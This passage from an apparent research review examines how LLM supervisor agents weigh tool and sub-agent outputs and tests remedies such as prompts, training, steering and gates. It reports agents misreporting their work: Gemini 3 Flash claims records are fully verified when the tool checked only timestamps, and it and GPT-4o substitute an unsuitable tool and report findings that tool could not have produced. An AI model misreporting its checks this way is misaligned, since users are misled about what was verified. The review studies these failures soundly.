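The campaign shows that a language-model agent can stop trusting part of a tool's output and act accordingly. Discovery also removed the potential from its selection rules, so the evidence for this isn't limited to the model's own account of its reasoning, which would be weak.

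A single campaign can't show how often this happens, and Cheng and colleagues built the system themselves and chose which parts of the log to print. They had no matching campaign in which the agent kept trusting the predictor, so we don't know how the distrust affected the result. Discovery proposed compound 3 in the first round, when it still accepted the predictions, and chose it mainly for its predicted solubility. The later distrust may have helped by keeping compound 3 from failing a cutoff on its predicted potential.

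Cheng and colleagues released the first version of the paper in June 2026, when the system was called CLIO. For the current version, scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory repeated the synthesis and the electrical measurements. Their work supports the chemistry but doesn't test the agent's judgment.

The paper does include a controlled comparison between Discovery and ExLLM, with six runs of each. But the comparison scored molecules with the same biased predictor, so neither system could gain by distrusting that predictor. When both systems had the targets, their best molecules scored about the same (0.599 for Discovery and 0.607 for ExLLM). A proper test of deference would repeat the campaign many times, using an accurate predictor in some runs and a biased one in others, and would vary whether the reference value was correct.

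Larger studies suggest that Discovery's change of mind was not typical. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by scientific agents in eight fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 percent of the runs and revised a belief after a refutation in 26 percent. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), Claude agents averaged 95 percent accuracy but only 41 percent on a measure that also reflects whether they used the evidence. They often kept their original answer after the researchers changed the data. Agents like the astronomy ones that relied on AstroSage are therefore probably more common than agents that question a predictor.

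Newer models may do better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that modern reasoning models can apply Bayes' rule exactly and stay consistent over more than ten pieces of data. But an agent also has to notice that a result bears on one of its beliefs, which Discovery did only in the second round.

### A verdict on a different question

A supervisor can also do the reverse of what Discovery did and treat a tool's verdict as covering more than the tool checked. For *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version in which an agent should act and one in which it should hold back. In one task, a health-data assistant had to match peaks in a person's heart rate with location and symptom records. Two of the location entries were about 7 kilometers but only 10 minutes apart, which Liu and colleagues intended to be an impossible journey on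 foot.

Gemini 3 Flash called a verification tool that checked only whether the times matched. The tool approved the records, and the model reported that the "timestamps have been verified and are in full alignment", then presented its findings with full confidence. The tool was right about the times, but the model took this to mean that the records as a whole were sound. The tool would have given the same verdict whether the locations were right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule its verdict left the odds on the locations unchanged, however reliable it was on timestamps.

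Seven kilometers in 10 minutes is 42 kilometers per hour, which is impossible for a walker but ordinary for a car. Some other models suggested that the person was "likely in transit". Liu and colleagues count this as a rationalization, but it could be true, which weakens the example. Still, none of the models calculated the speed or raised the question with the user. Annotators picked this case and 24 others by hand, and Liu and colleagues present the patterns in them as hypotheses.

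Another of these cases has no such ambiguity. The researchers removed the tool for reading a student's financial-aid application, which the task required. Gemini 3 Flash used a different tool and reported that the application showed no sign of a payment schedule. That tool returned only information about exemptions, so it could not have shown a schedule. GPT-4o made a similar substitution, while five other models declined to.

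## Tests of ways to improve a supervisor's deference

Telling a supervisor to ignore its specialists would prevent every harmful acceptance, but it would also throw away every correction. A test of any remedy therefore needs two numbers: the errors it prevents when the specialist is wrong, and the accuracy it costs when the specialist is right. Let r be the probability that the specialist is right. Let a be the share of its wrong outputs for which the remedy turns a wrong final answer into a right one, and b the share of its right outputs for which the remedy does the opposite. The change in accuracy is

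(1 − r) × a − r × b

so the remedy helps only if r < a / (a + b).

Suppose a warning in the purchasing assistant's prompt makes it correct 20 of every 100 wrong totals but introduce errors into 5 of every 100 right ones. The warning improves overall accuracy only if the calculator is right less than 80 percent of the time, and no company would keep a calculator that inaccurate.

Most studies report the fall in adoption of false answers instead of *a*. This fall is usually larger than *a*, because a supervisor that rejects a false answer may give another wrong one. Calculating the limit on *r* from the fall in adoption therefore favors the remedy.

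### Instructions in the prompt

Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six of their models. "Compare" told the model to weigh a tool's result against its own knowledge and the constraints of the task. "Verify" told it to check conflicting results with further tool calls, and "disclose" told it to report conflicts and explain its final answer. Each cell in the table gives accuracy when the results are correct, then how often the model adopts plausible errors. For the sub-agent, accuracy is how often the final summary agrees with the true version of the main claim.

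| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

"Compare" lowered adoption most in search and with the sub-agent, but it also made the models reject right results. In search, it prevented 7.8 adoptions per 100 false results and led to 3.3 fewer right answers per 100 correct results. Even if every prevented adoption became a right answer, "Compare" would raise accuracy only with a search tool that is right less than 70 percent of the time. With a tool that is right 94 percent of the time, it would lower accuracy by more than 2 points.

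The average fall of 7.8 points also overstates the improvement. GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate in search fell from 72.0 to 56.1 percent, partly because it received false results on 85 additional questions under the new instruction, presumably because it searched more often, and adopted only 13 of those errors. On the 316 questions where it received false results under both prompts, adoption fell only from 70.2 to 67.1 percent. Using these figures for that model reduces the average fall to about 5.7 points.

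The "verify" instruction was the best of the three, because it made the models adopt fewer false results from all three tools with no measurable loss of accuracy. It did so even though searching again or rerunning the program returned the same false answer. The models still adopted 70 percent of the false search results. The instruction might help more where the supervisor can consult an independent source, though the extra calls take time and money.

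The "Disclose" instruction hardly changed how often models adopted errors, but adoption is the wrong test for it. A model that repeats a false figure and warns the user about a conflict has followed the instruction but still counts as adopting the error.

Kim tried an instruction of this kind in the simulated chemical plant, where the supervisors' main failure was rejecting good corrections. Kim told the models that both their own reading and the specialist's prediction could be wrong, and instructed them, "Do not automatically defer to either source." In another version, the prompt also included the diagnosis the model had given without the specialist. The specialist alone was right 83.3 percent of the time.

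| Prompt | Final accuracy | Corrections accepted | Own right answers kept | Sum of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | 155 of 295 (53%) | 84 of 99 (85%) | 137 |
| With the instruction | 76.1% | 134 of 295 (45%) | 93 of 99 (94%) | 139 |
| With the instruction and earlier diagnosis | 72.2% | 80 of 295 (27%) | 99 of 99 (100%) | 127 |

The instruction was worded neutrally, but it made the models more likely to keep their own answers. The sum of the two rates barely changed, so the models had not become noticeably better at telling right advice from wrong. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

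Adding the earlier diagnosis lowered accuracy by a further 3.9 points, but it also eliminated harmful acceptances. A developer who measured only harmful acceptances would therefore have chosen the least accurate of the three prompts.

### More reasoning and better evidence

Letting a supervisor reason for longer seems to improve its own answers more than its use of advice. When Kim raised the reasoning effort of four models in the chemical plant, their accuracy without the specialist rose by 5.2 points, but their accuracy with it rose by only 2.2, which could be chance. They fell short of the better source by an average of 6.3 points at low effort and 4.2 at high effort, and both figures have wide margins of error. On the Case Western Reserve bearings, higher effort didn't reliably reduce the effect of wrong advice on any of the five models tested.

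Giving the models more specific evidence about the same bearings worked much better. The original description summarized the vibrations in general terms, such as how much energy lay in each frequency band. The improved one listed the frequencies at which each type of damage should appear and the strength of the signal there. In one case, damage to the bearing's outer ring would produce a peak near 107.3 hertz, and the recording had one at 108.4 hertz, 23.5 times as strong as the background. A model given this evidence has a specific reason to reject an adviser's claim that a different part is damaged.

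Kim then gave the models wrong advice on cases they had diagnosed correctly from both descriptions. With the improved description, they abandoned their correct answers an average of 25 percentage points less often, after adjustment for ordinary inconsistency. The estimate improved for six of the seven models, clearly for five of them, and did not change for the seventh.

A rational supervisor should behave this way, since stronger evidence for its own answer justifies more resistance to advice. But the comparison used only wrong advice, so it gives just one of the two numbers. The benefit also seems to require new information. In preliminary tests on the chemical plant, grouping the same measurements by subsystem did not make the models more resistant. A developer who wants this benefit has to find out which measurements would settle the question, and may need an engineer's help.

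### Information about the source

A supervisor with no record of its specialist's reliability could receive that information with each output.

Yang and colleagues added reliability labels to false search results and told six models to take the labels into account. The label "Low" reduced the models' adoption of the false results from 75.4 to 70.3 percent, while "High" left it at 74.9 percent. All six models adopted fewer errors under "Low" than under "High". Numerical ratings had even less effect. Adoption was 71.5 percent for a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7 percent for 0.95. The models could answer about half of the questions without a tool, so they should usually have preferred their own answer to one from a source rated 0.10.

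Adoption rates were between 71.1 and 72.4 percent whether the label named the source as Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X. Even a Reuters label lowered adoption by about 3 points, so the instruction to consider labels probably accounts for part of the effect. The test used only false results, so it doesn't measure how many correct ones a "Low" label would make a model reject.

*Agentic AI with Orchestrator-Agent Trust* (Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger gain. Two vision models diagnosed diseases from photographs of apple leaves, and an orchestrator that couldn't see the photographs chose the final answer. When the orchestrator had only the vision models' diagnoses, explanations and stated confidence, it was right on 48.1 percent of 160 test images. Its accuracy rose to 85.6 percent when the researchers also gave it a reliability profile of each vision model, including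 how often the model was wrong when more than 90 percent confident.

The profiles may have contributed little to this. The improved system also retrieved images of similar leaves and made the agents reconsider doubtful diagnoses using those images. The agents may have become better at diagnosis, which would raise accuracy even if the orchestrator's judgment stayed the same. Testing a version with the profiles but no retrieved images would separate the two effects.

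If sub-agents' names mislead a supervisor, a developer can hide them. Mao and colleagues tested this on one orchestrator, Minimax-M3, under three harnesses, using eight measures of failure for each. Hiding the sub-agents' identities improved 20 of the 24 scores. The score for missed risks fell by 6 to 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the orchestrator completed more of the users' work. However, the score for actual harm fell under only one harness, from 16.7 to 14.4, and rose slightly under the other two, from 17.6 to 18.1 and from 20.6 to 22.1. Hiding names therefore improved how the orchestrator made decisions more reliably than it reduced harm.

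Hiding names also had an advantage in the experiment because the names carried no information about which sub-agent was risky. In ordinary work, an orchestrator that can't see names might give a hard job to a weak model. A developer could replace the names with measured success rates, although the orchestrators in *DecisionBench* did no better work when they could look up such records.

Proving that the names were genuine made matters worse, as described earlier. The third defense required a check before the orchestrator authorized any change. Under two harnesses, this improved six of the eight measures, but under one of them it also raised the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. Under the remaining harness, OpenClaw, it worsened six of the eight. OpenClaw returned a safer response to the orchestrator in only 20 percent of tasks, so there was often nothing to check the risky advice against.

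### Training and steering

Changing the model itself was no more successful. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on factual questions with invented search results, using several standard methods:

- In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate successful runs. One version used only runs with correct results, and another added runs in which a model had resisted a false one.
- In *preference training*, the model sees two responses to the same false result and learns to prefer the one that resists it.
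- In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries the questions itself and receives a reward for right answers, whether the search result was correct or false.

Each cell again gives accuracy with correct results, then adoption of plausible errors.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning with examples of resistance | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8% / 83.1% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
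| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5% / 68.8% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

Both versions of fine-tuning lowered all three models' accuracy when they were given correct results. Fine-tuning on examples of resistance also made two of the models adopt more errors. Preference training reduced the adoption of errors in all three, but by only 1.1 to 4.7 points, and each model lost some accuracy. For Qwen3-30B, which improved most, the trade would be worthwhile only with a search tool that is right less than about 73 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning preserved almost all of the models' accuracy but reduced the adoption of errors in only one.

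Yang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of its words. All three versions they saved during this training adopted more errors and were less accurate than the original model.

One reason for these poor results may be that the search results often gave the models no way to recognize a false answer. When every result contains the same plausible false answer, only a model that already knows the right answer can tell that something is wrong. Training can make a model without this knowledge more or less suspicious in general, but can't teach it which results to suspect. The training was also small in scale, so larger efforts might succeed.

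In the code test, a model could often have recognized the error, and simple classifiers applied to its activations separated correct from false results almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues tried to use this signal through *activation steering*. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations after false results and after correct ones, then added a multiple of that difference to its activations while it worked on new problems.

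A small dose of steering made Qwen3-30B adopt the tool's false results less often and answer more accurately when the tool was wrong, without reducing its accuracy when the tool was right. Steering also lowered adoption in GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, but their accuracy didn't rise to match, so they often replaced the tool's wrong number with another wrong answer or none. At the largest dose, all three models lost accuracy even when the tool was right. Steering seems to make a model less likely to accept the tool's results without making it better at the calculation.

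A developer might do better to run an independent calculation whenever the classifier flags a possible error. This would not change the model's behavior when the classifier flags nothing. But it requires access to the model's activations, and a classifier trained on errors made by rescaling numbers may miss other kinds of error.

### Gates outside the model

A *gate* is a separate rule or program that decides which source to follow, so the supervisor doesn't have to. It works only if something it can measure predicts which source is right.

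Wang and Vemuri built a gate for the agents that copied a graph network. For each paper, the gate checked the linked papers whose subjects were known. If more than 40 percent of them shared a subject, it used the answer from the agent that could look those subjects up. Otherwise it used the answer from the agent with the graph network.

For papers that shared a subject with at least 70 percent of their linked papers, the gate raised accuracy from 71 to 83 percent, about half of the way to the oracle's 93. But accuracy fell from 44 to 41 percent in the middle group, and from 29 to 18 percent in the group with the fewest same-subject links. Overall, it fell slightly, from 48.1 to 47.5 percent. The gate can measure whether the linked papers agree with one another, but not whether they agree with the paper itself. If a machine-learning paper mostly cites statistics papers, the gate sends it to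 the wrong source with high confidence.

An evaluation on the first of five batches of papers had suggested an overall gain of 7 points, but the gain disappeared when Wang and Vemuri used all five. They had also used that first batch to choose the 40 percent threshold, which biased the early result in the gate's favor.

More elaborate gates didn't do much better. A trained router used four signals: the agreement among linked papers, the graph network's confidence, the number of links, and whether the linked papers' subjects conflicted with the network's answer. It reached 49.6 percent, while the oracle reached 65.6 percent.

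To estimate how much any gate could gain from these signals, Wang and Vemuri matched each paper with the 31 papers in the other batches that had the most similar signals, then chose the source that had done best on those 31. This reached 53.7 percent, and a cruder method of grouping similar papers reached 50.8. These methods therefore recovered between a sixth and a third of the possible gain, but only 12 to 14 percent of it on the Wikipedia network. A better method might recover somewhat more, but the main limitation seems to be that the signals contain too little information.

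A gate can also draw on the supervisor's own probabilities, as Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMargin*, showed with a rule that needs no training. A model answers a question once from memory and once with retrieved passages, and the rule chooses between the answers. It uses the average log-probability per token that the model gives each answer in three situations: with the question alone, with the passages alone, and with both. It then calculates two margins:

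- The *prior margin* is the retrieved answer's score minus the memory answer's score, given the question alone. A very negative value means that the model's memory strongly opposes the retrieved answer.
- The *binding margin* compares how much each answer gains when the model sees the question as well as the passages. It is the retrieved answer's gain minus the memory answer's gain.

The rule follows the retrieved answer if

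prior margin + 0.5 × binding margin > −1.5

The second margin is meant to catch names that are prominent in the passages but don't answer the question. Suppose the prior margin is −1.7. If adding the question raises the retrieved answer's score by 1.6 and the memory answer's by 0.4, the binding margin is 1.2, the total is −1.1, and the rule picks the retrieved answer. If the retrieved answer is a name that the passages merely repeat, adding the question might raise its score by only 0.4, the same as the memory answer's. The binding margin is then zero, the total is −1.7, and the rule keeps the memory answer.

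Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.3 from memory and 36.3 with retrieval on two sets of questions that require combining facts. The scoring gives partial credit for overlapping words. The rule raised the score to 42.6, which is 41 percent of the possible gain. For two smaller Llama models, it achieved 25 and 37 percent of the possible gain.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the rule kept the memory answer in 60 percent of the cases where that answer was better, and followed retrieval in 76 percent of the cases where the retrieved answer was better. The two percentages add up to 136. The same model's total was 110 in *MemToC*, where it had to choose between its memory and a tool while writing its answer. The questions and errors differ, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that a model's probabilities contain information about which source to trust that the model doesn't use when it answers. The rule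 needs access to those probabilities, and nobody has yet tested it on a large model.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest gate accepts a specialist's choice if the specialist's confidence is above a threshold. Developers of fast-and-slow agents use this gate to save money. A small, fast model makes routine decisions, and a large, slow one takes over when the small model's confidence is below the threshold.

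In *Thinking Fast, Anywhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to choose among listed options and paired it with a larger model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On simulated household tasks, the large model succeeded 96.3 percent of the time when it made every decision. The pair succeeded 95.5 percent of the time when the small model made only the multiple-choice decisions on which its confidence met a threshold, but 40.3 percent of the time when it made all of them. Errors accumulate over long tasks. If any mistake ruins a 30-step task, a model that is right on 97 percent of steps will complete only about 40 percent of tasks. On customer-service tasks, removing the threshold made no difference.

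The right threshold varied between types of work. With a single threshold, the small model made only 40 percent of the decisions in customer service, which was too cautious because the two models agreed on all of them. In online shopping it made 55 percent, and the large model disagreed with a fifth of those. Fitting a threshold to each type of work changed these shares to 98 and 41 percent. The fitting needed about 20 practice runs, since with only five the share in shopping could be anywhere from 19 to 75 percent. But fitting the thresholds changed overall success by only about a point, so a poor threshold did little damage here.

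Li and colleagues set the fitted thresholds by how often the small model agreed with the large one. This assumes that the large model is right whenever they differ, which is reasonable if the small model is a cheaper substitute, but not if it is a specialist with more knowledge than its supervisor. In the chemical plant, setting a threshold this way would have meant counting many of the classifier's best corrections as errors.

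A threshold also needs a trustworthy measure of confidence. *LoMASA* (Liu and Du, 2026) compared two measures in an assistant that helps salespeople decide whether to commit to a price. One was the probability a 35-billion-parameter model gave to each option, and the other was a confidence score the same model wrote out. The probabilities differed from actual accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, and the written scores by 12.5. The written scores were also worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones.

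Liu and Du set the thresholds to allow an error rate of about 10 percent. The assistant settled 38 percent of 1,512 simulated decisions by itself, and its choice of whether to commit was right in 89.4 percent of those. It left another 19.5 percent to the salesperson, and fixed pricing rules sent the rest to a manager.

Consulting a second model added almost nothing. When the first model's confidence was low, the assistant consulted a 27-billion-parameter model, but that model's confidence was high enough to settle only 1.5 percent of the decisions about committing. In a smaller test, it gave the same answer as the first model on all 53 decisions that the first had made alone. Here too, the models lacked the information they needed, because the right decision depended on the next day's costs. Showing the first model eight similar past cases with their outcomes raised its accuracy on whether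 to involve a manager from 71.6 to 89.7 percent, although the finished assistant still referred 90 decisions to a manager unnecessarily.

### Checks supplied by the system

A developer can ask a supervisor to check its work or give it a tool to check with. Wiedmann and colleagues compared these approaches using agents that had to run published scientific models. Their prompts ranged from not mentioning verification to telling agents not to submit an answer unless their own verification was convincing. The share of runs in which agents checked their answers against known solutions rose only from 19 to 22 percent. In about three quarters of the runs, agents checked only the format.

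They then gave two models a tool that scored the current answers whenever the agent asked. The share of runs that included a check against known solutions roughly tripled, regardless of the prompt. Part of this increase is automatic, because using the tool counts as such a check. But scores also rose for both models on every task, and the agents predicted their own scores more accurately. Runs also took longer and cost more.

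The "verify" instruction that Yang and colleagues tested may have worked better than these prompts because it was easier to follow. It specified another tool call after a conflicting result. The scientific agents had to devise their own check, and the easiest was to look at the format.

The scoring tool is a best case because it contained the right answers, and a developer who had all of those wouldn't need the agent. A realistic tool would score the agent on past cases with known answers, which gives a rougher estimate and may mislead if the new cases are different. Agents could also have used the tool to find answers by trial and error, but Wiedmann and colleagues found this in only 4.4 percent of runs, and leaving those runs out barely changed the results.

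Even this tool barely helped on the astronomy questions, where the agents relied on a specialist much weaker than themselves. A likely reason is that the tool scored only the answers they submitted. An agent that submitted AstroSage's answers would learn that about 67 percent were right, which could easily seem like a good result on difficult questions. To discover that it could get about 97 percent by answering the questions itself, it would have to write its own answers and have them scored too, and an agent that trusts the specialist has little reason to do so.

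A better check would score both the agent's own answers and the specialist's on a small sample of questions with known answers. The harness could run this check before the agent starts work, so that it would happen even if the agent had no doubts.
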